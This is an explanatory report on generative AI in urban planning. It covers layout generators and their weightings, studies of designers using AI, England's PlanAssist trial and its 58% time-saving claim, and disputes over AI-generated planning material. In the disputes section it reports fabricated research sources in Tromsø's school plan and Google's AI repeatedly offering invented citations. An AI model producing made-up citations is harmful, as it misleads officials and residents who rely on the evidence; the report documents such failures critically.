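| Homes 50%, open space 50% | 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75 | B |
| Homes 70%, open space 30% | 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82 | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69 | A |

The layouts tie when homes carry five-ninths of the weight, or about 56%. Whether homes should carry more or less than that in this town is a value judgement about homes and open space, which no site survey can settle. An officer makes a similar judgement in the planning balance, but does so for a scheme that already exists and gives reasons in a report. With a generator, someone sets the weights before the software runs, and the planner may never see a layout that loses under those weights.

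*Intelli-Planner* gives every measure the same weight, which amounts to a judgement that they all matter equally. With equal weights, adding a second measure of greenery increases greenery's share of the total.

In a real case from the 2023 experiment, the ranking of two planners depends on how service and ecology are weighted. The supplement to *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* lists each planner's scores. In Huilongguan, one planner scored 0.71 for service and 0.40 for ecology, while another scored 0.60 and 0.62. The second planner wins easily with equal weights, ties if service counts double, and loses with any higher service weight. The scores of the software's plans also changed with the service weight and what was requested. With a service weight of 2.0 and a request for more facilities, its plan scored 0.71 for service and 0.60 for ecology. With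 a weight of 0.5 and a request for more parks, its plan scored 0.43 and 0.89.

A planning team can run the software under several weightings and compare the top-scoring layouts, which at least makes the choice of weights visible. Some requirements probably shouldn't be part of the score. If policy sets a minimum amount of open space and Layout A falls below it, extra homes shouldn't make up for the shortfall.

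Diffusion models are also biased towards some layouts by the cities in their training data, though they have no weights of this kind to inspect. When He and colleagues applied their Chicago-trained model to sites in New York, it produced mostly north–south streets, as in Chicago's grid, even where the main roads ran diagonally.

### Resemblance and quality

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in urban science and practice*, suggest that what these tools can offer depends less on technical novelty than on whether people can evaluate them. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a poor starting point for evaluation because it measures only how closely generated images resemble a reference set. A model that draws an excellent but unfamiliar street pattern may therefore score worse than one that reproduces a district of car parks and severed streets.

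Asking people to compare images can have the same flaw. In *Generative AI for Urban Planning* (2025), experts and members of the public saw pairs of real and generated satellite images and chose the one that better matched a written description and the surrounding area. Both groups favoured the generated images. This is unsurprising because the model had generated them to fit the description, and it doesn't show that people would prefer to live in the places pictured.

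*Visually Sustainable but Spatially Broken?* (2026) separates looks from function more directly. The study scored 36 AI-generated scenes from two urban design studios in South Korea, with 47 students. Each scene was scored twice from 0 to 2 on each of five topics, first for what it showed, such as pedestrians or a tram, and then for whether the place could work, for example whether the footpaths connected and the tram had tracks and a platform. Walkability averaged 1.8 for looks and 0.7 for function. Transport averaged 1.3 and 0.2, because trams and buses appeared almost as decoration. Greenery and water had the smallest gap, at 1.9 and 1.4.

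One researcher scored all the scenes, and a second coder checked one-third of them. The two agreed least on whether the transport would work. The study also had no hand-drawn scenes for comparison, and students' own sketches may well also show a gap between looks and function. Even so, a gap of 1.1 on a two-point scale is too large to be explained by scoring alone.

The measures used in these experiments differ in how close they come to quality:

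| Measure | What a good score means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FID | The images resemble existing places | Whether those places work |
| Match with the brief | The proportions are as requested | Where things are and how they connect |
| Service and ecology scores | Facilities and green space are within reach of homes | Everything outside the formula |
| Blind votes by designers | The plan appeals to trained eyes | Faults that a drawing doesn't show |
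| Scores for spatial function | Routes, entrances and stops make sense together | Cost, land ownership and use after building |

### Designing with and without AI

The studies in which designers use a generative tool mostly rely on expert ratings, and nearly all their participants are students. One of the better studies is *Prompting Design* (Huff, George and Fernberg, 2026), in which 35 landscape architecture students in Utah each designed two residential projects, one by traditional methods and one with help from Midjourney, an image generator. Three licensed landscape architects rated the 70 designs out of 5, and their ratings agreed well.

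Originality averaged 2.67 with AI and 2.51 without. The difference was significant in a one-sided test, but the confidence interval for the effect includes zero, and originality was one of seven qualities the team tested. Function (2.82 with AI, 2.87 without) and overall quality (2.63 and 2.52) did not differ significantly. Raters who tried to identify the AI-assisted designs were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

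Students who said AI helped them more in exploring new ideas tended to get lower marks for function, with a correlation of −0.42. Huff and colleagues suggest that some of them got carried away by attractive images. That is plausible, but weaker students may also have relied on the tool more, and the team could not see how much each student used it.

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design*, gave 36 students, mostly without architectural training, half an hour to sketch a laboratory building unaided. They then had another half hour to revise the sketch, either with the image generator DALL-E 3 or by browsing real projects on the website ArchDaily. Average ratings rose from 2.82 to 2.90 with AI and fell from 2.92 to 2.79 with browsing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The eight judges barely agreed, and they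 rated the drawings' clarity and detail, not whether the building would work. Students' confidence in their general creativity fell after using AI and rose after browsing. The experiment ran in spring 2024, so the tool is now old.

Other results are mixed. In *Generative AI and Extended Reality in Collaborative Architectural Design Education* (2026), the four student teams with AI had a median score of 3.45 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the three without it, but seven teams are too few to establish a difference. In *How Generative AI supports human in conceptual design* (2025), experts gave higher overall ratings to groups that used ChatGPT or Midjourney than to an unaided group, but marked them down on cost.

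Researchers can see the designer's contribution more clearly when they vary it. *The Role of Urban Designers in the Era of AIGC* (2025) compared AI designs for small urban gardens made with different amounts of designer involvement, and found that designers' guidance significantly improved quality. The form of the tool may also matter. In *StreetDesignAI* (2026), 26 participants designed cycling streets both with ChatGPT and with a tool that assesses a street from the viewpoints of different simulated users. They rated the new tool's comparison feature 4.46 out of 5, but this rating does not measure the quality of the streets they designed.

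### More options or fewer

People who design with an example in front of them tend to copy it, often without noticing, which researchers call design fixation. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI images reduce or worsen it. Sixty people saw an example of a chatbot character with 14 distinctive features, and had 20 minutes to sketch as many different characters as they could. Some had no help, some had Google's image search and some had Midjourney.

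The fixation score was the share of the 14 features that reappeared in a sketch. The Midjourney users had the highest fixation, and they produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than people with no help. Some avoided fixating on the example but fixated on the AI's images instead. A planner whose first generated layout has houses around a central green might likewise draw five more versions of the green. Neither Huff and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues measured this, so the risk for site layouts is an inference from a character-drawing task that used a 2023 tool.

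The results of other experiments conflict. *Inkspire* (2025) reviews several. In one, an AI tool inspired people more than a search tool did. In another, designers explored little because they struggled to put their ideas into prompts.

AI generators may widen a planner's options by saving time. Drawing a layout by hand is slow, so a team may stop after two or three. In *Gen-AI-tecture* (2026), an architecture student reported trying "five or six quite different room layouts" with AI, where two or three would have been normal. Software can also produce layouts that depart from planners' habits. In the 2023 Beijing experiment, some planners grouped facilities of the same kind together, as traditional plans do, while the software spread them out and brought them closer to more homes.

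However, the extra options may be less varied than they look, or planners may not choose the unusual ones. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) showed 50 people sets of eight posters, handmade to imitate a page of AI results. When the posters varied widely in style, people picked one of the two in the middle of the range 56% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. When the posters were similar, they did so 34% of the time. Chen and Jiao conclude that more variety makes people more likely to choose the middle. The evidence for this is weak because the similar sets contained four central posters, and the study counted only two of them. There is better evidence that people favour the middle options in varied sets.

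Another worry is that AI tools fall back on default solutions. Two professors of urban design, Abeer Elshater and Hisham Abusaada, warn in *Question of Cities* that a language model asked about a congested street may suggest widening it, even where that would harm walking and heritage. The *Beyond Prompts* project at MIT's Leventhal Center began from a similar complaint, that prompt-based tools tend to produce generic or stereotypical designs.

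Both sides can be right, because one planner may see more layouts while planners as a group produce fewer kinds. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) makes this argument about whole industries that share the same few models. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports that 73 people with 73 different web design briefs used one tool and produced roughly a dozen distinct designs. Layouts should vary more than web pages because sites differ in shape, slope and local policy. But many of the web pages were alike despite their different briefs, so planning authorities have some reason to watch for several developers submitting the same housing estate design.

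There is fairly good evidence that generators increase the number of options. Whether they increase the range is unsettled, and most of the evidence that they narrow it comes from outside planning. In either case, the options respond to the brief the user typed in. The ten layouts from He and colleagues all arranged the same 19.7% of parkland, and none could show a planner that the site needed twice as much park or should have been left undeveloped.

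## Trials of report-drafting tools in planning offices

Trials in planning offices include parts of an officer's everyday work that exams and design studios leave out, such as incomplete forms, old maps and letters from neighbours. They should therefore be the best evidence on how AI drafting works in practice, but the organisations that commissioned or built the tools run most of the trials and publish much less detail than academic researchers do. The most developed trial is in England, where the government is testing PlanAssist, which it first called Augmented Planning Decisions.

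### From tender to 15 councils

The government opened the tender in November 2025, according to *Building better planning*, a page by its Incubator for AI, which builds software for public services. New procurement rules let the government judge live demonstrations as well as paperwork. Bidders had two weeks to build a working prototype, which planners and other experts assessed. In February 2026 the government chose Google Cloud, working with the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and the British AI company Faculty. Dezeen's *UK government hires Google to develop AI planning tool* (2026) lists AtkinsRéalis and PA Consulting among the losing bidders. The contract runs until May 2028 and can be extended by a year.

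Dezeen puts its value at £6.9 million, while the government's press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026), gives £8.2 million. Value added tax at 20% would explain most or all of the difference.

Testing began in May 2026 in Dorset and two London boroughs, Barnet and Camden. All three councils had volunteered, and the housing ministry picked them for their different settings and computer systems. This first phase, the alpha, was meant to test whether the prototype was useful to officers. In June the ministry's digital team, MHCLG Digital, wrote in *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) that it would decide at the end of the summer whether to add nine more authorities, and that any wider use would depend on the evidence.

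In October the government added 12 councils. *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026), by the architecture firm Urbanist Architecture, lists them as Ashford, Bristol, Cumberland, Lambeth, Newcastle, North Lincolnshire, Nottingham, Redbridge, Rochdale, South Gloucestershire, Stoke-on-Trent and Westminster. They will join in three groups during a 12-month beta phase that uses live applications. The government intends to offer the tool to every council in England by the end of 2027, subject to further testing, and councils will be free to decline it. A 12-month phase that starts in late 2026 ends in late 2027, which leaves little time to fix any problems before that deadline.

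### A rear extension, step by step

The steps below show how the tool works, using the example of the imagined family whose rear extension would darken the neighbours' kitchen. They follow two descriptions by the tool's developers: *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, by Larter and Thacker (2026), on Google DeepMind's website, and *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system*, by Maltby and Leow (2026), two directors at Faculty.

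The tool first checks the family's form, drawings and photographs for gaps, extracts the main details and puts them on one screen. If the form gives a depth of three metres and the drawing shows four, the tool ought to catch the mismatch at this stage. This stage probably offers some of the most dependable savings, because missing details delay a case whoever writes the report. MHCLG Digital's *Data-driven development management* (2026) explains that officers have to chase applicants for these details. The ministry is consulting on a compulsory data standard that would make applicants supply information in a consistent form.

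The tool then checks the site's constraints by comparing the address with records of listed buildings and protected trees, according to Blake's short news article *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots* (2026). The June prototype also drew overlays on Ordnance Survey maps and used Google Street View, a feature that MHCLG's *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (2026) mentions. Street View would help with a new porch, but it is much less useful for a rear extension because it shows the house from the street. Unless someone has sent in a photograph, the file may not show whether the neighbours' kitchen at the back has a second window.

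The tool then picks out the relevant national and local policies, gives a provisional view on whether the scheme complies with each, and cites the passages it relied on. The officer can click on each part of the analysis to see the information behind it. To say that the extension complies with the policy on neighbours' light, the tool has to find the policy and also decide that the loss of light is not "unacceptable".

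The tool then summarises the comments. Suppose the neighbours wrote three paragraphs about the value of their house and one line saying that a disabled relative spends most of the day in the kitchen. A summary such as "the neighbours object on grounds of light and property value" would be accurate but would omit the detail most likely to change an officer's mind. Maltby and Leow say that residents now use AI to write objections, and that officers receive more objections than ever. This makes summaries more useful, but it may also make them riskier if the one important line is surrounded by two pages of fluent padding.

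Finally, the tool drafts the report, including its reasoning and any conditions, such as a requirement for matching bricks. It recommends that the authority accept the application, accept it with conditions or decline it. An image in GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) shows an application form with a green stamp that reads "PlanAssist Recommended Approval - for planner review". The image seems to come from a video and may not match what officers see, but it correctly shows that the tool makes its recommendation before the planner's review.

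The officer can edit the reasoning or overrule the recommendation. Larter and Thacker say that officers review every line, though they could still miss errors. The tool also records each step, so a manager could later see which documents it used.

### Facts and judgements in the draft

A draft report on the family's extension might include the sentences in this table, which are invented.

| Sentence in the draft | Fact or judgement | How the officer can test it |
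|---|---|---|
| The extension would be four metres deep. | Fact | Measure the drawing |
| The site is outside any conservation area. | Fact | Check the authority's own map |
| The neighbours object on grounds of light and property value. | Fact, but a selective one | Read the letters |
| The local plan forbids unacceptable loss of light. | Fact | Read the policy |
| The effect on property value is not a material consideration. | Judgement about the law, and a settled one | Apply the usual rule |
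| The kitchen has only one window. | Fact | Visit, or ask for a photograph |
| The loss of light to the kitchen would be limited. | Judgement | Form a view, ideally on site |
| The development would be in keeping with the area. | Judgement | Form a view, ideally on site |
| The benefits outweigh the harm, so permission is recommended. | Judgement | Carry out the planning balance |

Statements of fact and judgement look alike in a draft report. "The loss of light would be limited" sounds as confident as "the extension would be four metres deep", and an officer who has just confirmed five measurements may not slow down to consider it. Citations help with the facts. A link to the local plan proves that the policy uses the word "unacceptable", but it can't prove that a particular extension's effect is acceptable.

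An authority could ask for drafts that mark each sentence as administrative or as a judgement, and leave the judgements for the officer to write. This would save less time, but it would show how much of the report is administrative. That is hard to tell at present because the tools' developers describe the whole process as routine work.

The table is also limited to sentences that appear in the draft, so if the tool never mentions the kitchen, the officer has no sentence to test. Urbanist Architecture points out that someone can check an incorrect quotation once they notice it, but a report that leaves out a constraint can look reassuringly complete. The firm advises officers to look for omissions as carefully as they check conclusions.

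### What the 58% measures

Larter and Thacker (2026) report in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* that PlanAssist reduced householder assessment times by up to 58% in the first phase. Others describe the figure differently. According to Urbanist Architecture, the government says that early testing cut the time spent on "key planning tasks" by 58%, while Google describes the figure as a reduction in the average officer time spent on householder assessment tasks.

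A saving of "up to 58%" is normally the best result, perhaps from one council or one type of case, which implies that the typical saving was smaller, whereas an average of 58% implies that some results were better. The overall saving also depends on which tasks were measured. If the key tasks take up 60% of the time an officer spends on a case, cutting the time spent on them by 58% saves about 35% of the total.

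Neither Blake nor Urbanist Architecture says how many cases the 58% figure is based on, how long the same work took without the tool, or who timed it. They also don't say whether the figure allows for the time officers spent correcting drafts, and they give no error rate or count of how often officers changed or rejected a recommendation. Blake notes that nobody has independently verified the figure or its scope.

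A large saving is still believable. Earlier planning software cut the time for validating and assessing householder applications by 40%, according to MHCLG Digital's *A year of transforming England's planning system* (2025). That software organised the work but lacked the same report drafting, so a tool that also drafts the report could plausibly save more time.

The missing error rate is a more serious gap than the missing baseline. An officer who approved every draft unread would save the most time, so a speed figure alone can't distinguish good drafts from careless review. A high rate of agreement between officers and drafts can't either, because authorities approve most householder applications and the two would often match anyway. The useful number is how often an officer who assesses the case without seeing the draft reaches a different conclusion from it.

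The beta phase is a good opportunity for the ministry to find out. Because the 12 new councils join in three groups, the ministry could compare those already using the tool with those still waiting. Officers could also assess a random sample of cases from scratch, and a second officer could compare their reports with the drafts. This would take up some of the hours the tool saves, but only for a small share of cases.

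### Officer hours and the eight-week wait

The government wants to cut the time to process a householder application from eight weeks to four, with near-instant processing of routine cases as the long-term goal. The 58% refers to hours of officers' work rather than calendar time, so it does not show that the government has reached the four-week target.

The earlier software's 40% saving came to 35 minutes per application in Lambeth. If the 40% figure applies to Lambeth itself, officers there previously spent just under an hour and a half validating and assessing each application. The family could therefore wait eight weeks, or 40 working days, while an officer spends part of one morning on their application.

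The rest of the time goes on queues, consultation, revised drawings and sign-off. Neighbours normally have 21 days to comment, and a faster draft does not shorten that period, so a four-week target leaves about one week for everything else. That target might be feasible for a simple case that arrives complete, but not for one where the officer asks the applicant to move a window and the neighbours then need to see the new drawings.

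Saving officer time can still shorten the wait by clearing the queue. If an understaffed team takes three weeks to start on an application, working faster will let it start sooner. How much sooner depends on how much of the delay comes from a lack of officer time, which the 58% figure doesn't measure.

A council on an old system will get more out of PlanAssist than one that has already modernised, though some of that gain would have come from any decent software. For Lambeth, one of the 12 councils joining the trial, a 58% cut from its original hour and a half per case would save about 51 minutes. If Lambeth already uses the earlier software and takes about 53 minutes, the same percentage would save only about 30.

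English authorities decided about 33,500 householder applications in the first quarter of 2026, or around 134,000 a year at that rate. As a rough estimate, saving 51 minutes on each would free about 114,000 hours a year. Maltby and Leow count 317 councils, so each would save about 360 hours a year on average, less than a quarter of one full-time job. Lambeth's times may be unusually short, since Larter and Thacker write that officers spend hours cross-referencing documents on a typical application. If the average case took four hours, the saving would be closer to 1,000 hours per council, or more than half a job.

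Most planning teams would welcome either, but both estimates look modest compared with the government's hope that the tool will help free enough planners' time to support 1.5 million new homes. That hope relies on the claim that householder cases make up nearly 70% of applications. The ministry's own statistics put them at about half of decisions, though the two figures may measure different things. Neither figure shows how much of officers' time these cases take, and an officer can spend longer on one disputed housing estate than on 50 loft conversions.

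### Who does the balancing

The government has described the tool's job in two ways that are hard to reconcile. According to Dezeen, the contract award notice says AI is to automate policy research, compliance assessments and report writing, but also "evaluating planning balance" and "decision reasoning". Four months after the contract began, MHCLG Digital told planners that the tool would handle administrative work such as finding policies and flagging constraints. It said officers would still balance the competing considerations, and "that will not change".

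The more likely explanation is that the ministry means the officer has the final say. The officer decides whether to adopt the tool's balance, and in that sense the balancing remains with the officer. This is a safeguard, but a narrower one than most readers of the June post would have understood. The ministry may instead have narrowed its plans between February and June, but the developers' accounts from that June suggest otherwise. Larter and Thacker say that the tool drafts the report's rationale, and Maltby and Leow say that it recommends a decision.

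Any recommendation implies a judgement about how to balance competing interests. A draft that recommends approving the family's extension implies that the neighbours' darker kitchen matters less than the case for the extra bedroom, even if it never discusses how the two were weighed. The officer then tends to ask whether the draft has got that balance wrong, instead of asking how much the loss of light should count.

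A draft passes the second question more easily. Weight is a matter for the decision-maker, so a range of answers is usually reasonable, and a draft anywhere in that range gives the officer no obvious reason to change it. An officer who would have narrowly refused the extension when working alone might read a draft that recommends approval, find it defensible and sign it. An auditor would find no mistake and a court would have no reason to intervene, but the family would have its permission because of the model. If this happened in even a few per cent of cases, the model's tendencies would gradually determine how much neighbours' light counts in every council that used it, without any councillor or officer having chosen that.

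Defenders of the tool can fairly reply that a junior officer often writes the report and a senior one signs it, so the senior officer already reads a finished recommendation. Officers also differ among themselves, and two families on the same street may get different answers depending on who handles the file. A tool that applied the same standard to both might be fairer. For an extension to which nobody objects, these arguments are probably enough. But under the existing arrangement at least one person has worked from the evidence to a conclusion, usually after visiting the site, and when a tool drafts the recommendation it is possible that nobody does.

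Maltby and Leow expect officers to keep using their judgement where policies overlap or conflict. The software could be designed to ensure this by withholding its recommendation until the officer has recorded a view, or by giving none when a case depends on how a word like "unacceptable" is interpreted. A tool that the ministry has tested for summarising public comments already gives no advice or recommendations and does not weigh people's views. The team behind it regards this as a strength.

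### Public comments on plans

That tool, PlanAI, comes from the University of Liverpool and Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, the joint planning service for Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire. It deals with plan-making, where a single consultation can draw thousands of comments. The university trained a language model on 15 years of Cambridge's consultation data. The model sorts each comment, or part of one, by policy area, then summarises all the comments on each chapter, policy or site.

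In the first test, PlanAI summarised responses to three consultations on guidance documents in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026). Summarising took almost 99% less time, but it was only part of the job. Planners had spent more than 60 hours logging and summarising the 320 submissions, with about 18 of those hours spent on the summaries, according to Local Government Lawyer's *New AI planning tool summarised thousands of public consultation pages in minutes*. If staff still had to log the submissions by hand, the whole task would take around 30% less time. PlanAI also produced an overview of all the responses, which the planners hadn't attempted.

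There is less evidence on accuracy. The project team compared the AI summaries with the human ones and said it saw no noticeable differences. That is encouraging, but the team had built and commissioned the tool, and it ran the test in the same place that the training consultations came from.

The second test was better because it took PlanAI to five other authorities: Greenwich, Hull, Milton Keynes, Tameside and the Liverpool City Region. With a further £45,000 from the ministry, they tried it on their own local plan consultations. They supplied figures for how long earlier consultations had taken by hand, and their officers reviewed the summaries. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports a gain of around 90%.

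In that post, the ministry also describes problems that the percentage does not reflect. Some authorities spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting data and rerunning the tool before they had usable results. Officers in Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments from 600 people, found that the tool had attached some comments to the wrong policies, particularly where policies overlapped. Some early reports on themes did not show how many people had raised each issue, so a complaint from two residents could look as widespread as one from 200. The ministry does not say how often these errors occurred. It describes the output as a very good first draft that officers still have to check.

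A misfiled comment is harder to notice than a badly worded one. An officer who reads the summary for the flooding policy has no reason to suspect that the best comment about flooding is under "open space". To catch the error, someone has to check where a sample of the original comments was filed.

Greater Cambridge has also tried having residents do some of the checking. In its local plan consultation, a related tool summarised each person's comment as they submitted it and let them amend the summary before it went to the councils. The person who made a comment is best placed to notice if the summary misses a point. About 5% of people opted out of AI summarising, and officers read their responses in the traditional way.

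### Extract and the records behind the checks

PlanAssist can check a site against a conservation area or a protected tree only if somebody has turned the record into data. Many councils still keep these records on paper or in scanned files, sometimes with handwritten notes. Extract, a tool that the Incubator for AI built with the ministry, converts them into data. Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud Summit* describes how language models, including Google's Gemini, first read the text for dates, places and decisions. Image-analysis software then traces the boundaries on the old map. The Incubator says Extract takes about two minutes to extract the key information.

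MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026) reports that every planning authority in England has had free access to Extract since June 2026. After trials with 20 authorities, the government expects the tool to save the average council around 255 hours on work that would otherwise take more than 500.

Errors here can carry over into PlanAssist. If Extract draws the boundary of a tree preservation order a few metres off, the oak at the end of the family's garden may fall outside it. PlanAssist would then correctly report that its data show no protected tree, and the officer would have no reason to question it. Urbanist Architecture warns that a missing entry in a dataset doesn't prove that no restriction exists, and advises checking the council's source records. That is sensible, but doing it for every case would take up much of the time the two tools are supposed to save. Checking each record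 carefully once, when it is converted, is more efficient.

### London's inquiry and trials elsewhere

The government's trial is getting some outside scrutiny from the planning committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that holds the city's mayor to account. London Assembly's *How is AI being used in planning in London?* (2026) describes the committee's investigation into the use of AI, which was still under way in late November, according to London Assembly's *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026). London is a good place for it because five of the 15 PlanAssist councils are there: Barnet, Camden, Lambeth, Redbridge and Westminster. The committee could usefully ask them for the figures missing from the coverage of the 58%, starting with how often their officers rejected a draft.

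Some councils are also working with smaller companies. MHCLG Digital's *The planning technology projects changing the planning system* (2026) features a tool for validating and processing applications, developed by Leeds City Council and a firm called Xylo. The partnership says the tool streamlines administrative tasks, makes planning data easier to access and leaves officers more time for complex work. The government expects the same benefits from PlanAssist.

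Outside England, the better-known trials have concentrated on checking applications. In April 2025 California's governor announced that the city and county of Los Angeles would use software from Archistar, an Australian company, to speed up permits for rebuilding after the January wildfires. The software compares a design with the zoning and building codes and shows applicants any problems before they apply. The New South Wales government has given councils grants to try AI tools, with much of the emphasis on helping people submit complete applications.

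For the family's extension, this covers the first three steps, up to where somebody has to decide what counts as unacceptable. Los Angeles can take it further than an English council could because its codes specify more in advance.

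## Recorded errors and disputes over AI-generated planning material

The published results of the office trials give no error rate, so most of the evidence on particular mistakes comes from disputes. British disputes have mostly involved material that residents and applicants submitted. The clearest case of a public authority making the mistakes itself comes from Norway.

### Long objections in Wiltshire and the Midlands

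In a planning appeal in Wiltshire, an objector known only as PK submitted a statement of more than 50 pages that raised 12 issues. The inspector suspected AI use because of the statement's detail, lengthy citation of appeal decisions and case law, and unusual layout and phrasing. As far as the inspector knew, PK was not a planning professional, yet the document would have been "a significant undertaking even for the most experienced planning consultant". According to TLT's *New Welsh guidance, the use of AI in planning and other updates*, a law firm's blog post from March 2026, the inspector thought undeclared use of AI would be unreasonable behaviour because the appellant had to respond to so many points. Such behaviour can lead to an order to pay the other side's costs, but the inspector gave PK the benefit of "some substantial doubt" and made no order, so the appellant bore the cost of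 replying.

TLT mentions no false statement in PK's document. The inspector suspected AI use mainly because the document seemed too ambitious for its apparent author. This is a weak test, because a retired lawyer could write such a document without AI and still come under suspicion. A consultant who did use AI would probably go unnoticed, since consultants normally produce long documents full of citations.

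In Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, Paul Smith, managing director of Strategic Land Group, describes a Midlands case in which one resident sent more than 500 apparently AI-generated emails about an application for new homes. They included a 160-page "report" attacking the applicant's 35-page transport statement. Smith says the report was full of errors, hallucinations and irrelevant information. He writes from the developers' side and doesn't name the application, so outsiders can't check how bad the report was.

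The burden on the council is easy to believe, though, because officers have to read and record AI-written comments like any others, even if they contain nothing relevant. At three minutes each, 500 emails would take 25 hours, about as much time as PlanAssist might save on 29 householder applications in Lambeth. The applicant may also have to pay a transport consultant to answer the 160 pages.

Residents no longer need much skill to write planning objections. By November 2025 they could pay for websites offering "policy-backed objections in minutes", according to Planning Portal's *Planning news* (2025). One, Objector, charges £45 and also produces committee speeches and videos for lobbying councillors. Duck (2026), in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*, says officers commonly receive large volumes of nearly identical letters making wide-ranging legal claims that have little connection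 to the proposal. Duck, a property lawyer, warns that the number of objections can influence councillors even when the points are weak.

Smith also gives the example of a resident opposing 160 homes who accidentally sent the council a whole conversation with ChatGPT instead of the finished letter. ChatGPT had drafted a letter from the resident's own concerns and linked them to planning policy. When the resident asked whether it could add anything else, it suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and cumulative impact. All of these can be proper planning considerations, so an officer would have had to deal with each one, whether or not it was a problem on that site.

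Smith takes this as a sign that the council was hearing what the software generated rather than what the resident thought. That may be too harsh, because a resident may care about flooding without knowing that it counts in a planning decision, and a paid consultant would have asked about it too. Duck makes a similar point about fairness, noting that applicants have long had professional help that most residents could not afford. Unlike the software, though, a good consultant would look at the site and drop the points that don't apply.

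### The mural in Glasgow

In Glasgow, Balmore Estates applied to paint a mural on a listed building in Elmbank Street and included an AI-generated image that it called an "artist's impression". The image showed a worker in a flat cap above a steam train, wind turbines, Highland cows and a stag. It also showed a bald eagle, a North American bird, and the heads of the birds and one cow were malformed.

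The Skinny's *Backs To The Wall* (2026) recounts how a Reddit user asked whether the image of a mural proposed for a listed building looked AI-generated. The council had already granted consent by the time the story reached the news in January 2026. In STV News' *Planners grant permission for AI-generated mural for listed building*, a council spokesman referred questions about the content to whoever was leading on the design. The company's director, Derek Paterson, said the image would have "nothing to do with the mural". The street artist Rogue One said he would design and paint the real mural himself, and that the mock-up was only a tool for securing permission and exploring funding, according to STV News' *'AI-generated mural was just to get ball rolling', artist insists*. The applicant, artist and council faced some ridicule, but no wall had to be repainted.

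The council may not have made a planning error. The mural's effect on a listed building depends on things like its size, colours and position, and probably very little on the species of eagle. The more serious problem is that nobody can tell from the picture what the council agreed to. If the finished mural will look quite different, officers judged the effect of something that nobody intends to paint. A condition requiring the council to approve the final design would solve this. The same problem could matter more for a housing scheme if an attractive AI image shows mature trees or a gap between houses that are not in the scaled drawings.

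### A Norwegian council's school plan

The best-documented case in which a public authority was the author comes from Tromsø, a city in northern Norway. On 18 February 2025 the municipality began consulting on a plan to close eight schools and reorganise its nurseries, supported by a background document that reviewed research. The plan concerned public services rather than a building application, but the work was similar. Officials had to gather evidence about particular places, apply principles that councillors had adopted, and recommend something many residents opposed.

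Several of the research sources cited in the document did not exist. Three education researchers at the University of Tromsø discovered this and gave their findings to the local newspapers, according to SKUP (2026), which publishes Norwegian journalists' accounts of their investigations. One of the newspapers, iTromsø, then searched library databases and the national register of research, and phoned researchers whose work was cited. *Skolen min* (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026) describes the newspaper's investigation. The story broke on 27 March, more than five weeks into the consultation.

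The municipality stopped the consultation, withdrew the plan and commissioned an outside review. Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* reports that the director responsible for schools stepped down, saying that a leader must take responsibility for errors in their area. Giske and colleagues say the municipality's chief executive also had to leave, but their newspaper had exposed unlawful purchasing too, so the invented sources may not have been the only reason. Residents were also affected, having attended nine public meetings about the withdrawn plan.

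The outside review, PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), explains why the sources were not caught. The municipality had no system for checking the work. Each person was responsible for the quality of their own part, and managers reviewed the work too generally to find mistakes. Nobody had labelled the AI text, although the municipality's guidelines required it, and staff had received no training. The newspaper later obtained several hundred pages of chat logs. According to Giske and colleagues, these show that the project manager had told ChatGPT not to check the quality of the text and sources.

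PwC found no reason to think that the invented sources changed the recommendation, because councillors had already decided in 2021 that they wanted fewer, larger schools. The municipality paid for this review, and PwC did not independently verify what it was told. The explanation is plausible but only partly reassuring, because if the recommendation did not depend on the research, residents who read the research to understand why their school should close were misled.

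Giske and colleagues considered the document's worst fault to be its lack of local analysis, which its smooth policy language concealed. Parents and staff had already complained at the public meetings that the analysis was thin and the factual basis weak. They knew their schools and could see that the document didn't describe them. University researchers recognized that the cited literature didn't exist because they knew the field, and neither group would have found both problems alone.

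### Environmental assessments

Large projects often need an environmental assessment, a long technical document that consultants usually write and few people read in full. This makes it an obvious candidate for AI drafting, but also means that errors can go unnoticed. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of their major decisions. PNNL, a US government laboratory, has compiled more than 120,000 searchable documents from these reviews and built a benchmark for systems that write individual subsections (PNNL, 2026).

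In *Beyond the hype*, a set of slides for a professional conference, the American environmental consultant Lauren Schramm (2026) says agencies already receive AI-generated documents with fabricated citations, incorrect references to regulations, and generic text that could describe any site. Schramm's example of generic text is a paragraph that calls wetlands "very important" several times without giving their location or the project's effects on them. The slides do not identify any project, agency or author.

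In the blog post *Phantom science*, the marine scientist Chris Parsons (2026) describes looking up citations in an unnamed government report that supported a major project. The cited papers did not exist, but most of the links led to real papers on unrelated subjects. The false citations all supported the claim that the project would do no environmental damage. When Parsons asked Google's AI for a real source on the topic, it repeatedly offered more invented ones. Parsons inferred from this that AI had written the report, but nobody has confirmed it.

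Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* warns businesses that AI errors could expose a permit to challenge, but the only faulty document it mentions is a federal report on children's health. Lawyers who advise on environmental reviews seem to have no more relevant example.

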